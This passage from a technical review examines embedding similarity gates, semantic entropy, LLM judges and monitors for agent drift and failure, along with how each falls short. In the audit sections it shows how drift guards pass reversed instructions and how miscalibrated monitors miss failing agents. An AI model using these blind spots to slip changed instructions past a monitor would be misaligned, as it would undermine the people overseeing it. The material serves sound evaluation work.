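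The narrow setting works only if equivalent answers have almost identical vectors. A cosine of 0.98 gives a link strength of just 0.14, so many paraphrases would count as disagreement. Raveendran and colleagues' method has a similar limitation. It puts all the answers in one group only if their vectors are practically identical, and otherwise divides them into two or more groups. Ten different wordings of one fact would therefore get a positive entropy.

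This may not have mattered much in their test, because the prompt asked the LLMs to answer "as briefly as possible" and usually included five examples. Brief answers vary less in wording, so an NLI model is less likely to treat equivalent ones as different. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form. This difference could also explain why semantic entropy did much better in Raveendran and colleagues' study. On TriviaQA, it scored between 0.77 and 0.79 for their four LLMs, but between 0.46 and 0.67 for the three in Hoche and colleagues' test.

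The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A plain encoder may be a good enough operator for brief, uniform answers, while retraining may matter more when answers vary in form. But the studies used different LLMs, so a better check would be to test all the operators on brief and free-form answers from the same LLM. Raveendran and colleagues used Falcon-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and two versions of LLaMA-2-7B. All of the LLMs in these studies were fairly small and are now old, so the results may not hold for current models.

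### Labels that share the detector's errors

SINdex has the strongest reported results of the variants with plain encoders. It had the highest AUROC in all 16 combinations of LLM and dataset, and scored 0.91 to 0.94 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. But these figures are unreliable because Abdaljalil and colleagues marked an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.95, using the same encoder and cutoff as the detector.

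The labels and the detector can therefore be wrong in the same cases, and the test counts these errors as successes. If the encoder can't distinguish a false answer from the reference, the label will be "correct", and the detector is likely to group that answer with any right ones and report low uncertainty. If an LLM states the right fact in differently worded sentences, the encoder may place them far from a short reference and from one another. The label will then be "hallucination", and the detector will report high uncertainty.

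In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) also label answers by their cosine similarity to a reference, using the detector's own embeddings, so their AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA needs the same caution.

Datta and colleagues avoided this problem by marking an answer as correct if it contained the reference text. In a manual check on questions about facts such as capitals, this rule was right in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in the other languages. In their tests, classifiers trained on an LLM's internal states did better than the LaBSE version of semantic entropy. They didn't test an NLI version, so the result doesn't show whether replacing the NLI model helped or hurt.

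### When the answers agree on a falsehood

Even a perfect operator would miss a falsehood that the LLM repeats every time, because the entropy would correctly be 0. This limits how well any agreement measure can predict errors. Suppose the sampled answers are unanimous for a share $s$ of the false answers and a share $r$ of the true ones. Unanimous answers all get the lowest possible score, so a unanimous false answer can at best tie with a unanimous true one. Even if every other false answer scores above every true one, the AUROC can't exceed

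$$1 - s + \frac{sr}{2}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $r = 0.8$, the limit is 0.82. The detector could catch at most 70% of the false answers without lowering its threshold to 0, at which point it would flag every answer.

Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, fits this pattern. The retrained encoder's average of 0.759 may also reflect such repeated errors, but Hoche and colleagues don't report how often the false answers were unanimous.

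Karimi and colleagues try to catch false agreement by raising the uncertainty score when the largest group looks fragile, for instance because it is small or loosely clustered. In their example, nine of ten answers name Sydney and one names Canberra. The adjustment raises the score from 0.55 to 0.62, above the threshold of 0.58, and the system declines to answer. The adjusted score is

$$\hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1 + (\lambda - 1)u}$$

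where $u$ is the original score and $\lambda$ is at least 1. If all ten answers name Sydney and form one group, $u$ is 0, so $\hat u$ is also 0 for any $\lambda$. The method therefore works only if at least one answer differs enough to form its own group.

The example also doesn't match the method's formula, which assigns each answer partly to every group, in proportion to its similarity to the group's centre. The example gives the Sydney group a total weight of 0.87, which would require the vectors for Sydney and Canberra to point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.92. With a more realistic cosine of 0.91, the weights would be about 0.51 and 0.49, and the original score would be almost at its maximum of 1. The system would then decline to answer even if nine of the ten answers correctly named Canberra.

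Phillips and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced an LLM's usual answer with the most typical one from a sample. This reduced the rate of false answers for almost every LLM and dataset, but not for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. When that model's usual answer was wrong, very few of the sampled answers were right, so there was seldom a better one to choose. They describe the model as "confidently wrong" and say that its answers collapse around the false one.

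Their detection results suggest a different explanation, that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on TriviaQA may have differed from one another. An agreement measure could then detect the model's uncertainty even if no right answer was available. Semantic entropy and the volume measure had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.82 for Qwen3-8B, higher than for any of the other three LLMs, which would be surprising if it usually repeated the same false answer.

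Answers can also disagree without any of them being false. Asked to name a moon of Jupiter, an LLM might say Europa on one run and Io on another. Semantic entropy would count this as uncertainty, although both answers are right. Hoche and colleagues train their encoder on the assumption that all right answers to a question give the same fact. If the judge accepted both moons, the training would pull the two answers' vectors together. That would prevent a false alarm on this question, but the encoder would learn which answers are acceptable rather than which ones give the same fact.

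## Audits of similarity thresholds in agent systems

A misleading uncertainty score does limited harm if a person still reads the answer. But in agent software, a similarity gate usually acts on its score alone. It may discard a note, reuse an old answer or let a rewritten instruction through without anyone seeing the comparison.

### What the gates decide

*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes an agent memory system that refuses to store a new note if its cosine similarity with an existing note is above 0.92. A later clean-up step compares the stored notes and, if two have a similarity above 0.95, hides the one ranked less important without consulting an LLM. A correction that changes one detail of an old note could therefore look like a duplicate. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* does a similar job for documents.

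Other gates compare an output with an approved text. Promptfoo, a tool for testing LLM applications, can pass an output whose similarity to an expected answer reaches a threshold (0.8 in the documentation's example). If the developer lists several expected answers, matching one is enough.

Drift monitors check whether an agent has moved away from its task or its earlier behaviour. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a stability index that combines twelve measures, including the cosine similarity between an agent's outputs at different times. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. Cosine similarity has a weight of only 0.10, so if it fell from 1 to 0 and the other measures stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.90. Rath tested the index only in simulations, which are weak evidence of how well it would work on real agents.

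Embeddings can detect some kinds of drift. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) compares text with a set of reference texts to detect when an agent departs from its assigned persona. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 with references written for the task and 0.75 with a generic list of keywords. The test had only 100 synthetic prompts, and random scores gave an AUROC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.50, so small differences mean little. A change of persona may also alter much more of the wording than a reversed instruction does.

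### A drift guard that never fired

In August 2026, Frias audited a drift guard that raises an alarm if a rewritten instruction's cosine similarity with the original is below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the original's meaning and 15 that preserved it. The guard raised no alarm for any of them. The lowest score among the 56 altered instructions was 0.832. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction that began "Administer the study drug", and it scored 0.9608.

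Raising the cutoff would not have helped much. Frias measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of altered rewrites a gate catches and the share of faithful rewrites it passes. A gate that passes everything scores 0.5. Even the best cutoffs, chosen using the test data itself, reached only 0.573 on the first set of rewrites and 0.550 on the second.

The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of change. A value above 0.5 means that faithful rewrites tended to score closer to the original than altered ones did.

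| Change to the instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

All the values are below 0.5, so the altered instructions tended to look more faithful than the faithful ones. Negation was not the hardest change to detect, which matches the minimal-pair results. The values are imprecise because the first set had only five faithful rewrites and the second had only ten.

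Frias also tested parts of two widely used toolkits at their default settings. Depending on the encoder, the LlamaIndex answer evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. When two documents disagreed, LangChain's filter dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time, so an LLM downstream might see only one side of the disagreement.

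An example in LlamaIndex's documentation suggests that a similarity threshold may have to fall within a narrow range. "The sky is typically blue" scored 0.875 when compared with a paragraph explaining the colour of the sky. An apology for not having enough context to answer scored 0.722, although it contained nothing about the sky.

Developers might have noticed such failures if their tests had included pairs with similar wording but opposite decisions. Frias examined four test suites for these components and found no such pairs.

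### Separating wording from meaning

The guard may have failed because its encoder doesn't register reversed decisions at all, or because it registers them but responds more strongly to changes in wording. To find out which, Frias built a test that varies the decision and the wording separately. Each original instruction has four kinds of rewrite. This table illustrates the design with invented rewrites of the study-drug instruction.

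| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Withhold the trial drug from every participant who reports chest tightness | Anyone complaining of a tight chest must get no further doses |
| **Opposite decision** | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | Keep dosing people even if they complain of a tight chest |

Frias measured lexical overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The two rewrites with close wording each have an overlap of 0.69 with the original, and the two with distant wording each have 0.05. Comparing rewrites within a column therefore tests the effect of the decision, and comparing them within a row tests the effect of the wording.

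The real test had two tasks, deciding whether two hypotheses differ and deciding whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task had ten originals, with one rewrite per cell, for a total of 80 pairs across both tasks. Frias ran nine encoder configurations based on seven models.

People who write test sets usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they often write a new sentence to restate it faithfully. In Frias's data, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had about 0.06. A test that compares only these two groups can't show whether an encoder is responding to the decision or to the wording.

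Frias simulated such a naive test by comparing each of the ten close reversals with each of the ten distant restatements in each task, which gives 100 comparisons per encoder and task. An encoder that ignored both meaning and wording would get about half of them right. In 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task, the encoder got all 100 wrong, and in the other five it got at most four right.

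This pattern also misled Frias during the study. In an early comparison, reversals moved the vector less than restatements did in all 180 cases, which seemed to be a basic flaw of the encoders. Frias withdrew that claim after a review found that the reversals had much higher overlap than the restatements. Among pairs with matched overlap, reversals moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The naive test is still relevant to deployment because a gate will make the same errors if live reversals keep most of the words and faithful rewrites replace most of them. Live rewrites may be less extreme, however. In the drift guard's second set, the faithful rewrites had overlaps from 0.06 to 0.79, and the overall AUROC was 0.267 instead of nearly zero.

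### How much sensitivity to meaning remains

With overlap balanced, the encoders did much better, though the results varied widely. The table gives their AUROCs for detecting each difference.

| Difference to detect | Range over nine configurations | Drift guard's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Close or distant wording | 0.975 to 1.000 | In the same range |
| Same or opposite decision, hypotheses | 0.490 to 0.808 | 0.535 |
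| Same or opposite decision, constraints | 0.440 to 0.815 | 0.440 |

Every encoder detected the difference in wording almost perfectly. Most also detected the decision to some extent, with median AUROCs of 0.740 and 0.728 on the two tasks, but the drift guard's encoder was close to chance on both tasks.

The best encoders could separate complete reversals from paraphrases even when both shared most of their words with the original. A BGE encoder reached 0.90 on hypotheses and 0.79 on constraints, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.82. These figures are imprecise because each cell had only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Still, eight of the 18 such comparisons were clearly above chance, so encoders can sometimes detect reversals.

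A fixed cutoff loses much of this sensitivity, because the scores also depend on how much of the wording has changed. In Frias's data, the best cutoffs for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

Frias tested five cutoffs taken from real software and vendors' advice. Across all encoders and tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. At the median, the two error rates, for reversals passed and faithful rewrites blocked, therefore averaged 47.5%. The paper doesn't break these errors down by the four cells of the design.

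The same cutoff can also be stricter for one encoder than for another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compared stored queries using two encoders. The typical cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.55 with MiniLM and 0.85 with gte-base. With gte-base, even random pairs averaged more than 0.55. If a developer switched from MiniLM to gte-base and kept the cutoff at 0.55, the gate would pass nearly everything.

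### Two studies of failing agents

Cutoffs can also stop working when the agent changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a lightweight monitor on runs of several LLM agents. The monitor learns from successful runs what a normal next step looks like and raises an alarm if its prediction errors accumulate.

Dubey's monitor has no sentence encoder, although the abstract refers to "semantic embeddings". It splits each text into overlapping three-character strings and uses a fixed hash function to turn them into 32 numbers. It also uses other data, such as which tools the agent called. Its failures are therefore not evidence about embedding models, though they show what can happen to a calibrated monitor.

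Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to one based on Llama 3.1-8B with matching tasks and tools. On the Llama agent, the monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The features were still informative, but the baseline for normal behaviour learned from the Qwen agent did not fit the Llama agent.

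On an outside benchmark, the monitor's ranking transferred better than its alarm threshold. Its AUROC was 0.745, but with a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of the failures.

Dubey also compared the monitor with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge caught 55% of failures overall and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent received corrupted information. The monitor caught every corrupted-information case in the same data. It also caught 66% to 86% of goal-drift cases on most of the datasets that included them, so the two methods' strengths partly overlapped.

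The second study, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), did test a sentence encoder. It examined customer-service agents that failed without an error message, usually by giving up early. For each run, Naagarajan and Streif used a small MiniLM encoder to measure how far the agent's text was from the average text of successful runs. They did the same with the agent's internal states, and also tried two measures that ignore content.

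| Signal | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Text similarity detected failures less well than transcript length with both domains combined, but better than length in retail. Its combined score was lower than its score in either domain. Internal states did best in every column, and they also did better than text in most, but not all, of the tests on arithmetic and financial questions.

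The text similarity results depended heavily on which model wrote the customer's side of the conversation. Text similarity had an AUROC of 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer but only 0.547 with a local open model, while the AUROC for internal states rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The exact figures are uncertain because the two datasets had only 21 and 13 successful runs, but the drop for text similarity is large.

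Outdated calibration caused the drop in Dubey's study, but it can't explain this one, because Naagarajan and Streif calibrated the detector separately on successful runs from each dataset. Recalibration fixed Dubey's monitor because the signal was still there, whereas in these conversations the text signal seems to have weakened.

The text-similarity and internal-state detectors also missed different failures. In the GPT-4o dataset, Naagarajan and Streif found 18 failures that only the internal-state detector flagged and 28 that only the text-similarity detector flagged. The first group included normal-looking requests with made-up order numbers. The second included short messages handing the customer to a human. These messages had distinctive wording but gave the internal-state detector little to measure.

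### From chosen pairs to live traffic

An audit of chosen pairs, like other tests on minimal pairs, can't show how often each kind of change occurs in live traffic, and the miss rate may be different there. One LLM generated Frias's test pairs, which are mostly short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them.

The rarity of failures also affects how many alarms are correct. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, and a detector flags a share $t$ of failures and a share $f$ of good runs, the share of its alarms that are correct is

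$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector flagged 63.2% of failures and was set to flag 10% of good runs. Its precision was 98% on test data in which 87% of runs failed. At the same flagging rates, precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

A live gate may also select the pair it judges. A semantic cache, for example, searches all its stored questions for the closest match, which may be a near miss unlike any test pair. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) tested nine encoders on labelled pairs and in a simulated cache. On the labelled pairs, an encoder trained for caching had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.833, and six general encoders had 0.620 to 0.660. Scores were lower in the simulated cache, where precision averaged over every possible rate of reuse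 was 0.445 for the caching encoder and 0.354 to 0.380 for the general ones.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. If a share $p$ of queries have a valid match, a perfect encoder can answer that share without error. When the cache answers a larger share $c$, its precision can't exceed $p/c$. The average is therefore at most

$$p + \int_p^1 \frac{p}{c}\,dc = p(1-\ln p)$$

This gives a precision of 0.81 if 45% of queries have a valid match, as in the test, but only 0.33 if 10% do. The measured precision may also be slightly too low, because Baral and colleagues count only the labelled match as correct, even if the cache returns another valid one.

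Live traffic also varies from one service to another. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) applied the same similarity cutoff of 0.97 to several streams of queries. The cache reused answers for 66% of chatbot prompts, 23% of search queries and 0.3% of a mixed stream. They set limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of queries that could receive a wrong answer. The cutoff met the limit in only 9 of 15 tests. In the worst case, about 5% of queries received a wrong answer, which was 10.3 times the limit.

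*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) attributes such problems to heavy overlap between the similarity scores of right and wrong matches. Calibrating the cutoff on early traffic didn't reliably solve the problem. In one test by Cui and colleagues, topics arrived in sequence, and a cutoff set on the first 10% of queries led to more than 11 times the permitted errors.

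Their own system measures the error rate while it runs. It sends a random share $\phi$ of the queries that it could answer from the cache to the LLM instead, then checks whether the stored answer would have been right. If $A$ of these stored answers are wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers that users received is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}A$$

With a share of 5% and four wrong answers, the estimate is 76. Random selection makes the estimate correct on average even if the traffic changes, but with only four errors, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to nearly 200.

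The estimate also depends on how the system decides an answer is wrong. For search queries, human reviewers were stricter than the labels in Cui and colleagues' benchmark. A drift guard has no new LLM answer to compare with, so a person or an LLM judge would have to read a random sample of the rewrites the guard approved.

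## Experiments in retraining the encoder or replacing it

An encoder that could detect a reversed instruction would be cheaper than having a person or an LLM judge check what a similarity gate approves. Two papers from 2025 tried to fix how encoders handle negation. The alternative is to replace the encoder with an LLM judge, for every text or only for the doubtful ones.

### Giving some entries more weight

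In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), an earlier version of *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao first measured how encoders treat negation. Cao used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program added a negated version of one sentence from each pair.

When a sentence and its paraphrase were rated above 0.8, eight recent encoders placed the sentence closer to the paraphrase than to its negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so about half the time, so they treated a negation much like a loose paraphrase.

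The repair leaves the encoder unchanged and adjusts the comparison. A cosine is a sum with one term for each entry of the vectors, so it is possible to work out which entries help. For a text $t$, its paraphrase $p$ and its negation $n$, the contribution of entry $k$ is

$$v_k = \frac{t_k p_k}{\|t\|\,\|p\|} - \frac{t_k n_k}{\|t\|\,\|n\|}$$

A positive value means that the entry makes the paraphrase look closer than the negation. Cao averages these contributions over many triplets, divides them by the largest average, and turns each result $\bar v_k$ into a weight:

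$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

The program multiplies each entry by its weight before computing the cosine. The constant $a$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and setting it to 0 leaves the cosine unchanged.

For example, suppose a text has the vector (1, 0.2), its paraphrase (1, 0.6) and its negation (1, −0.1). The negation's cosine with the text is 0.96, higher than the paraphrase's 0.94. If this were the only training triplet and $a$ were 0.5, the second entry would get about 2.9 times the weight of the first. The negation's cosine would then fall to 0.69 and the paraphrase's to 0.87.

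Real encoders improved much less. The eight encoders' average accuracy at choosing between a paraphrase and a simple negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. The correlation between their cosines and the human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

Cao suggests using the weights only for tasks that involve negation and the original vectors for everything else. That works for a developer who knows the task in advance. But a developer building an answer checker doesn't know whether the next false answer will contain a wrong "not" or a wrong name.

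### Training on negated and hedged sentences

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes a fix that changes the encoder itself. GPT-3.5 rewrote ordinary sentences in six ways. Four negated the sentence, for instance with "not", "no" or an opposite word ("the plane is grounded"). The other two hedged it with a word like "reportedly" or a phrase like "it's not entirely clear".

HedgeMPNet is the encoder MPNet after contrastive training on 248,000 triplets. Each triplet has an original sentence as the anchor, a hedged version as the positive and a negated version as the negative. The triplets came from 31,000 sentences, eight from each, that remained after a filter removed rewrites that differed too much from the original wording.

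For example, the cosine similarity of "Global warming is real" to "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The table gives results on negation tests and on the general benchmark MTEB, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (opposite search queries) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
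| ExcluIR (queries that exclude something) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT (similarity of negated sentences) | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3 (altered biomedical statements) | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| MTEB, classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| MTEB, clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| MTEB, retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| MTEB, average of 56 datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each NevIR item has two queries that differ in a negation, and each query matches a different document. An encoder that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries and fails the item. MPNet did this so often that it scored far below the 25% expected from guessing. HedgeMPNet did much better but still failed most items.

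The MTEB average drops only slightly, but scores fall by about seven points in retrieval and clustering, two of the main uses of encoders. A developer could keep the old encoder for search and use HedgeMPNet only for checking, but would then have to store two sets of vectors.

Using hedged sentences as positives is questionable for a truthfulness check. If a source says that a drug may reduce pain and an LLM writes that it does, the LLM overstates the evidence, yet this training moves the embeddings of the two sentences closer together. In Frias's audit, replacing "must" with "should" was already among the changes that the drift guard handled worst.

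### Whether the repairs extend to other errors

Neither paper tested changed numbers, swapped roles or wrong names, and neither put the repaired encoder inside a truthfulness detector. By contrast, Hoche and colleagues trained their factual-equivalence encoder on many kinds of wrong answers and tested it in working agreement measures.

Indirect evidence suggests that repairing one error does little to fix others. Cao applied weights learned from simple negations to SemAntoNeg, where the right paraphrase can combine a negation with an antonym, as "not bad" does for "good". These weights raised the average accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 58.6% to 61.0%, while learning new weights from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised it by 14.5 points. Weights that transfer so poorly from one form of negation to another are unlikely to help much with names.

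Opitz and Michail tested a close equivalent of Cao's method on numbers, a linear model that barely improved the match between similarity and numerical distance.

Fine-tuning can damage other abilities. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* also used the triplets to train Llama-3-8B, an ordinary LLM. Its average on the four negation tests rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 75.4% to 67.1%, largely because of calculation errors. This drop is a reason to test numbers separately after any such fine-tuning, although doing arithmetic is a different skill from noticing a changed number.

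Before this training, Llama-3-8B scored 74.0% on NevIR by reading the query and both documents together. That is far above HedgeMPNet's 40.6%, though the LLM is much larger and takes more compute to run.

### Encoders and LLM judges on the same pairs

Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-KG*, compared encoders, LLM judges, an NLI model and word-overlap measures on the same texts. They started from knowledge graphs, which store facts as two entities and the relation between them, such as "Henry VIII – child – Elizabeth I". They built the test pairs as follows:

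1. Draw a small group of connected facts from the graph.
2. Make a changed copy by removing or replacing some entities or relations.
3. Have GPT-4o write two texts from the original facts and one from the changed copy.
4. Have GPT-4o reconstruct the facts from each text, and discard the text if they don't match exactly.

Two texts from the original facts make a pair with the same meaning, while an original text and a changed one make a pair with different meanings. A person checked 100 of the texts and found 99 correct.

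Wei and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for recognising pairs with the same meaning. Half the pairs have the same meaning, so a method that accepted every pair would score about 0.67. The table shows their results averaged over four domains.

| Method | Relation removed | Relation replaced | Entity removed | Entity replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (text-embedding-3-large) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
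| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| NLI model (DeBERTa) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The encoder did better than the LLM judges at flagging missing information. But leaving out a fact does not make an answer false, and the prompt asked only whether the texts were semantically similar, so the judges may have detected the omissions and accepted them anyway. Replacing a relation usually makes a text false, and both LLM judges and the NLI model did better than the encoder at flagging those replacements.

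Two test conditions made the encoder's score of 0.92 for replaced entities easier to reach. The number of changed items could be up to 70% of the number of entities in the graph, so many altered texts contained several wrong names. Encoders and word-overlap measures also used cutoffs tuned on similar pairs, while the LLM judges had no tuning.

The results for replaced relations varied widely by domain.

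| Domain | Average words per text | Encoder | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | NLI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 87 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Finance | 112 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| General knowledge | 155 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Biology | 199 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Wei and colleagues attribute such differences to the domains. But the judges and the NLI model did best on the two domains with the shortest texts, so length may explain part of the pattern. The LLMs tested are old, and current ones may do better.

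### What sways an LLM judge

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length directly, with newer judges. The study took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one sentence in each by inserting "not", replacing a name, place or date, or swapping "and" with "or". Seven LLMs then scored each passage's similarity to its original from 0 to 100.

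All seven models lowered the score most for negation and least for swapping "and" and "or", but the size of the drop varied greatly. When comparing a single sentence with its negation, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave an average score of 18, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 52.

Scores rose with passage length. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of at least 90, compared with only 16% for GPT-4o. A gate requiring a score of 80 would therefore pass nearly all of these reversals if GPT-5.6 Sol were the judge.

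Three other features of the test also moved the scores:

- **Position.** GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised a change in the first half of a passage by up to 5 or 6 points more than one in the second half. For the other judges, the difference was at most about one point in passages with their original context.
- **Context.** Surrounding the changed sentence with text on an unrelated topic raised the average score in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and change, by up to 9.7 points. Related text may contradict the changed sentence and so make the change seem more serious.
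- **Instructions.** Gemma 4's average for negated passages was 81 with the main prompt. It rose to 91 without the descriptions of score bands and fell to 64 with a rubric that stressed equivalence.

A high score doesn't prove that the judge missed the change. If one sentence in 19 differs, about 95% of the sentences are identical, so 95 is a reasonable similarity score. The judge wasn't asked whether the passages contradict each other. An LLM judge that grades overall similarity can therefore show the same weakness as an encoder, even if it detects the error. Asking for a verdict on each claim avoids this problem.

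LLM judges also miss errors when they look for them directly. Sinha's GPT-4o-mini judge missed a third of the hallucinations in HaluEval. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted hallucinations through a chain of four LLM agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. A GPT-4o judge detected 72.0% of them in the researcher's output but only 50.9% after the reviewer had finished. The false claims apparently became harder to recognise as each agent reworked the text, which is a reason to check early.

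### A cheap screen before the judge

Running an LLM judge on every answer may cost too much, so a developer might use an encoder to screen the answers first. The system accepts any answer whose cosine similarity with the source is above a cutoff and sends the rest to the judge.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false. The screen accepts 40 of the false answers and 660 of the good ones, and forwards the other 300 to the judge. The judge catches 90% of the false answers it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

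| Arrangement | Answers the judge reads | False answers caught | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 90 | 45 |
| Screen, then judge | 300 | 54 | 12 |
| Screen, then a perfect judge | 300 | 60 | 0 |

The screen cuts the judge's work by 70% and reduces false alarms. But the 40 false answers it accepts never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge can't catch more than the other 60. In general, the whole system's coverage is the share of false answers the screen forwards multiplied by the share of those the judge catches.

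The errors a screen accepts are also likely to be those closest to the source. A typical screen would accept the yellow-sky answer from LlamaIndex's example, though a judge that compared it with the reference would probably catch the error at once.

A stricter cutoff sends more errors to the judge, but also more good answers. The combined detector would avoid only about one in eight judge calls on RAGTruth, and almost none on HaluEval, at the false positive rates Sinha measured near 95% coverage.

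*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, checked for hallucinations in two stages, the first of which flagged too many answers. Lynx-70B, an LLM trained to detect hallucinations, checked all 2,989 answers, and GPT-5 reread the ones it flagged. Only 36% to 57% of the flags were correct, depending on the version of the assistant. GPT-5 could remove the false alarms, but it could not recover any hallucination that Lynx had missed. With 70 billion parameters, Lynx also takes much more compute to run than an encoder.

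### Tests of two-stage checking

*RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors get past a screen that needs very little computation. The screen uses features such as shared words, matching numbers and answer length, without an embedding model. It took about 6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, compared with 146 for an NLI model.

On RAGTruth, 34.9% of all answers were unfaithful, as were 14.1% of the half that the screen rated safest. If that half skipped the judge, the system would miss about 71 of the 349 unfaithful answers in every 1,000, so it could catch at most about 80% of them. The results also differed widely between tasks. In the safest half of the answers to questions, 6.7% were unfaithful, compared with 53.6% in the safest half of the descriptions written from data.

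The screen also transferred badly to new sources of questions. On HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.879 when its training data included all six sources, but averaged 0.466 on sources left out of its training data. Training on 200 labelled examples from the new source instead gave 0.685. A developer therefore needs labels from the new source before trusting such a screen to accept answers on its own.

Other tests in 2026 used a stronger first stage called a decision model. It reads the question and the text together and returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, without writing anything. The system keeps confident verdicts and sends uncertain ones to an LLM.

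Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested adding an LLM judge after Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, on 5,003 judgments with human labels. The LLM judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev, but when Jev was confidently wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Adding a low-cost LLM judge after Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with cutoffs chosen using the test labels. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, so the 96% could overstate how often the judges were wrong together.

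An encoder might share fewer errors with an LLM judge because the two work so differently. That would make the judge more useful as a second stage, but only for the errors that the encoder forwards to it.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that two decision models could match a much stronger judge on one benchmark, at lower cost, by sending it only some of the items. On LLMBar, which tests whether an answer follows its instructions, sending 17% of the items to Claude Opus 5.5 gave 91.7% accuracy, the same as sending them all. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, the system sent 60% of the items to Opus and scored 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

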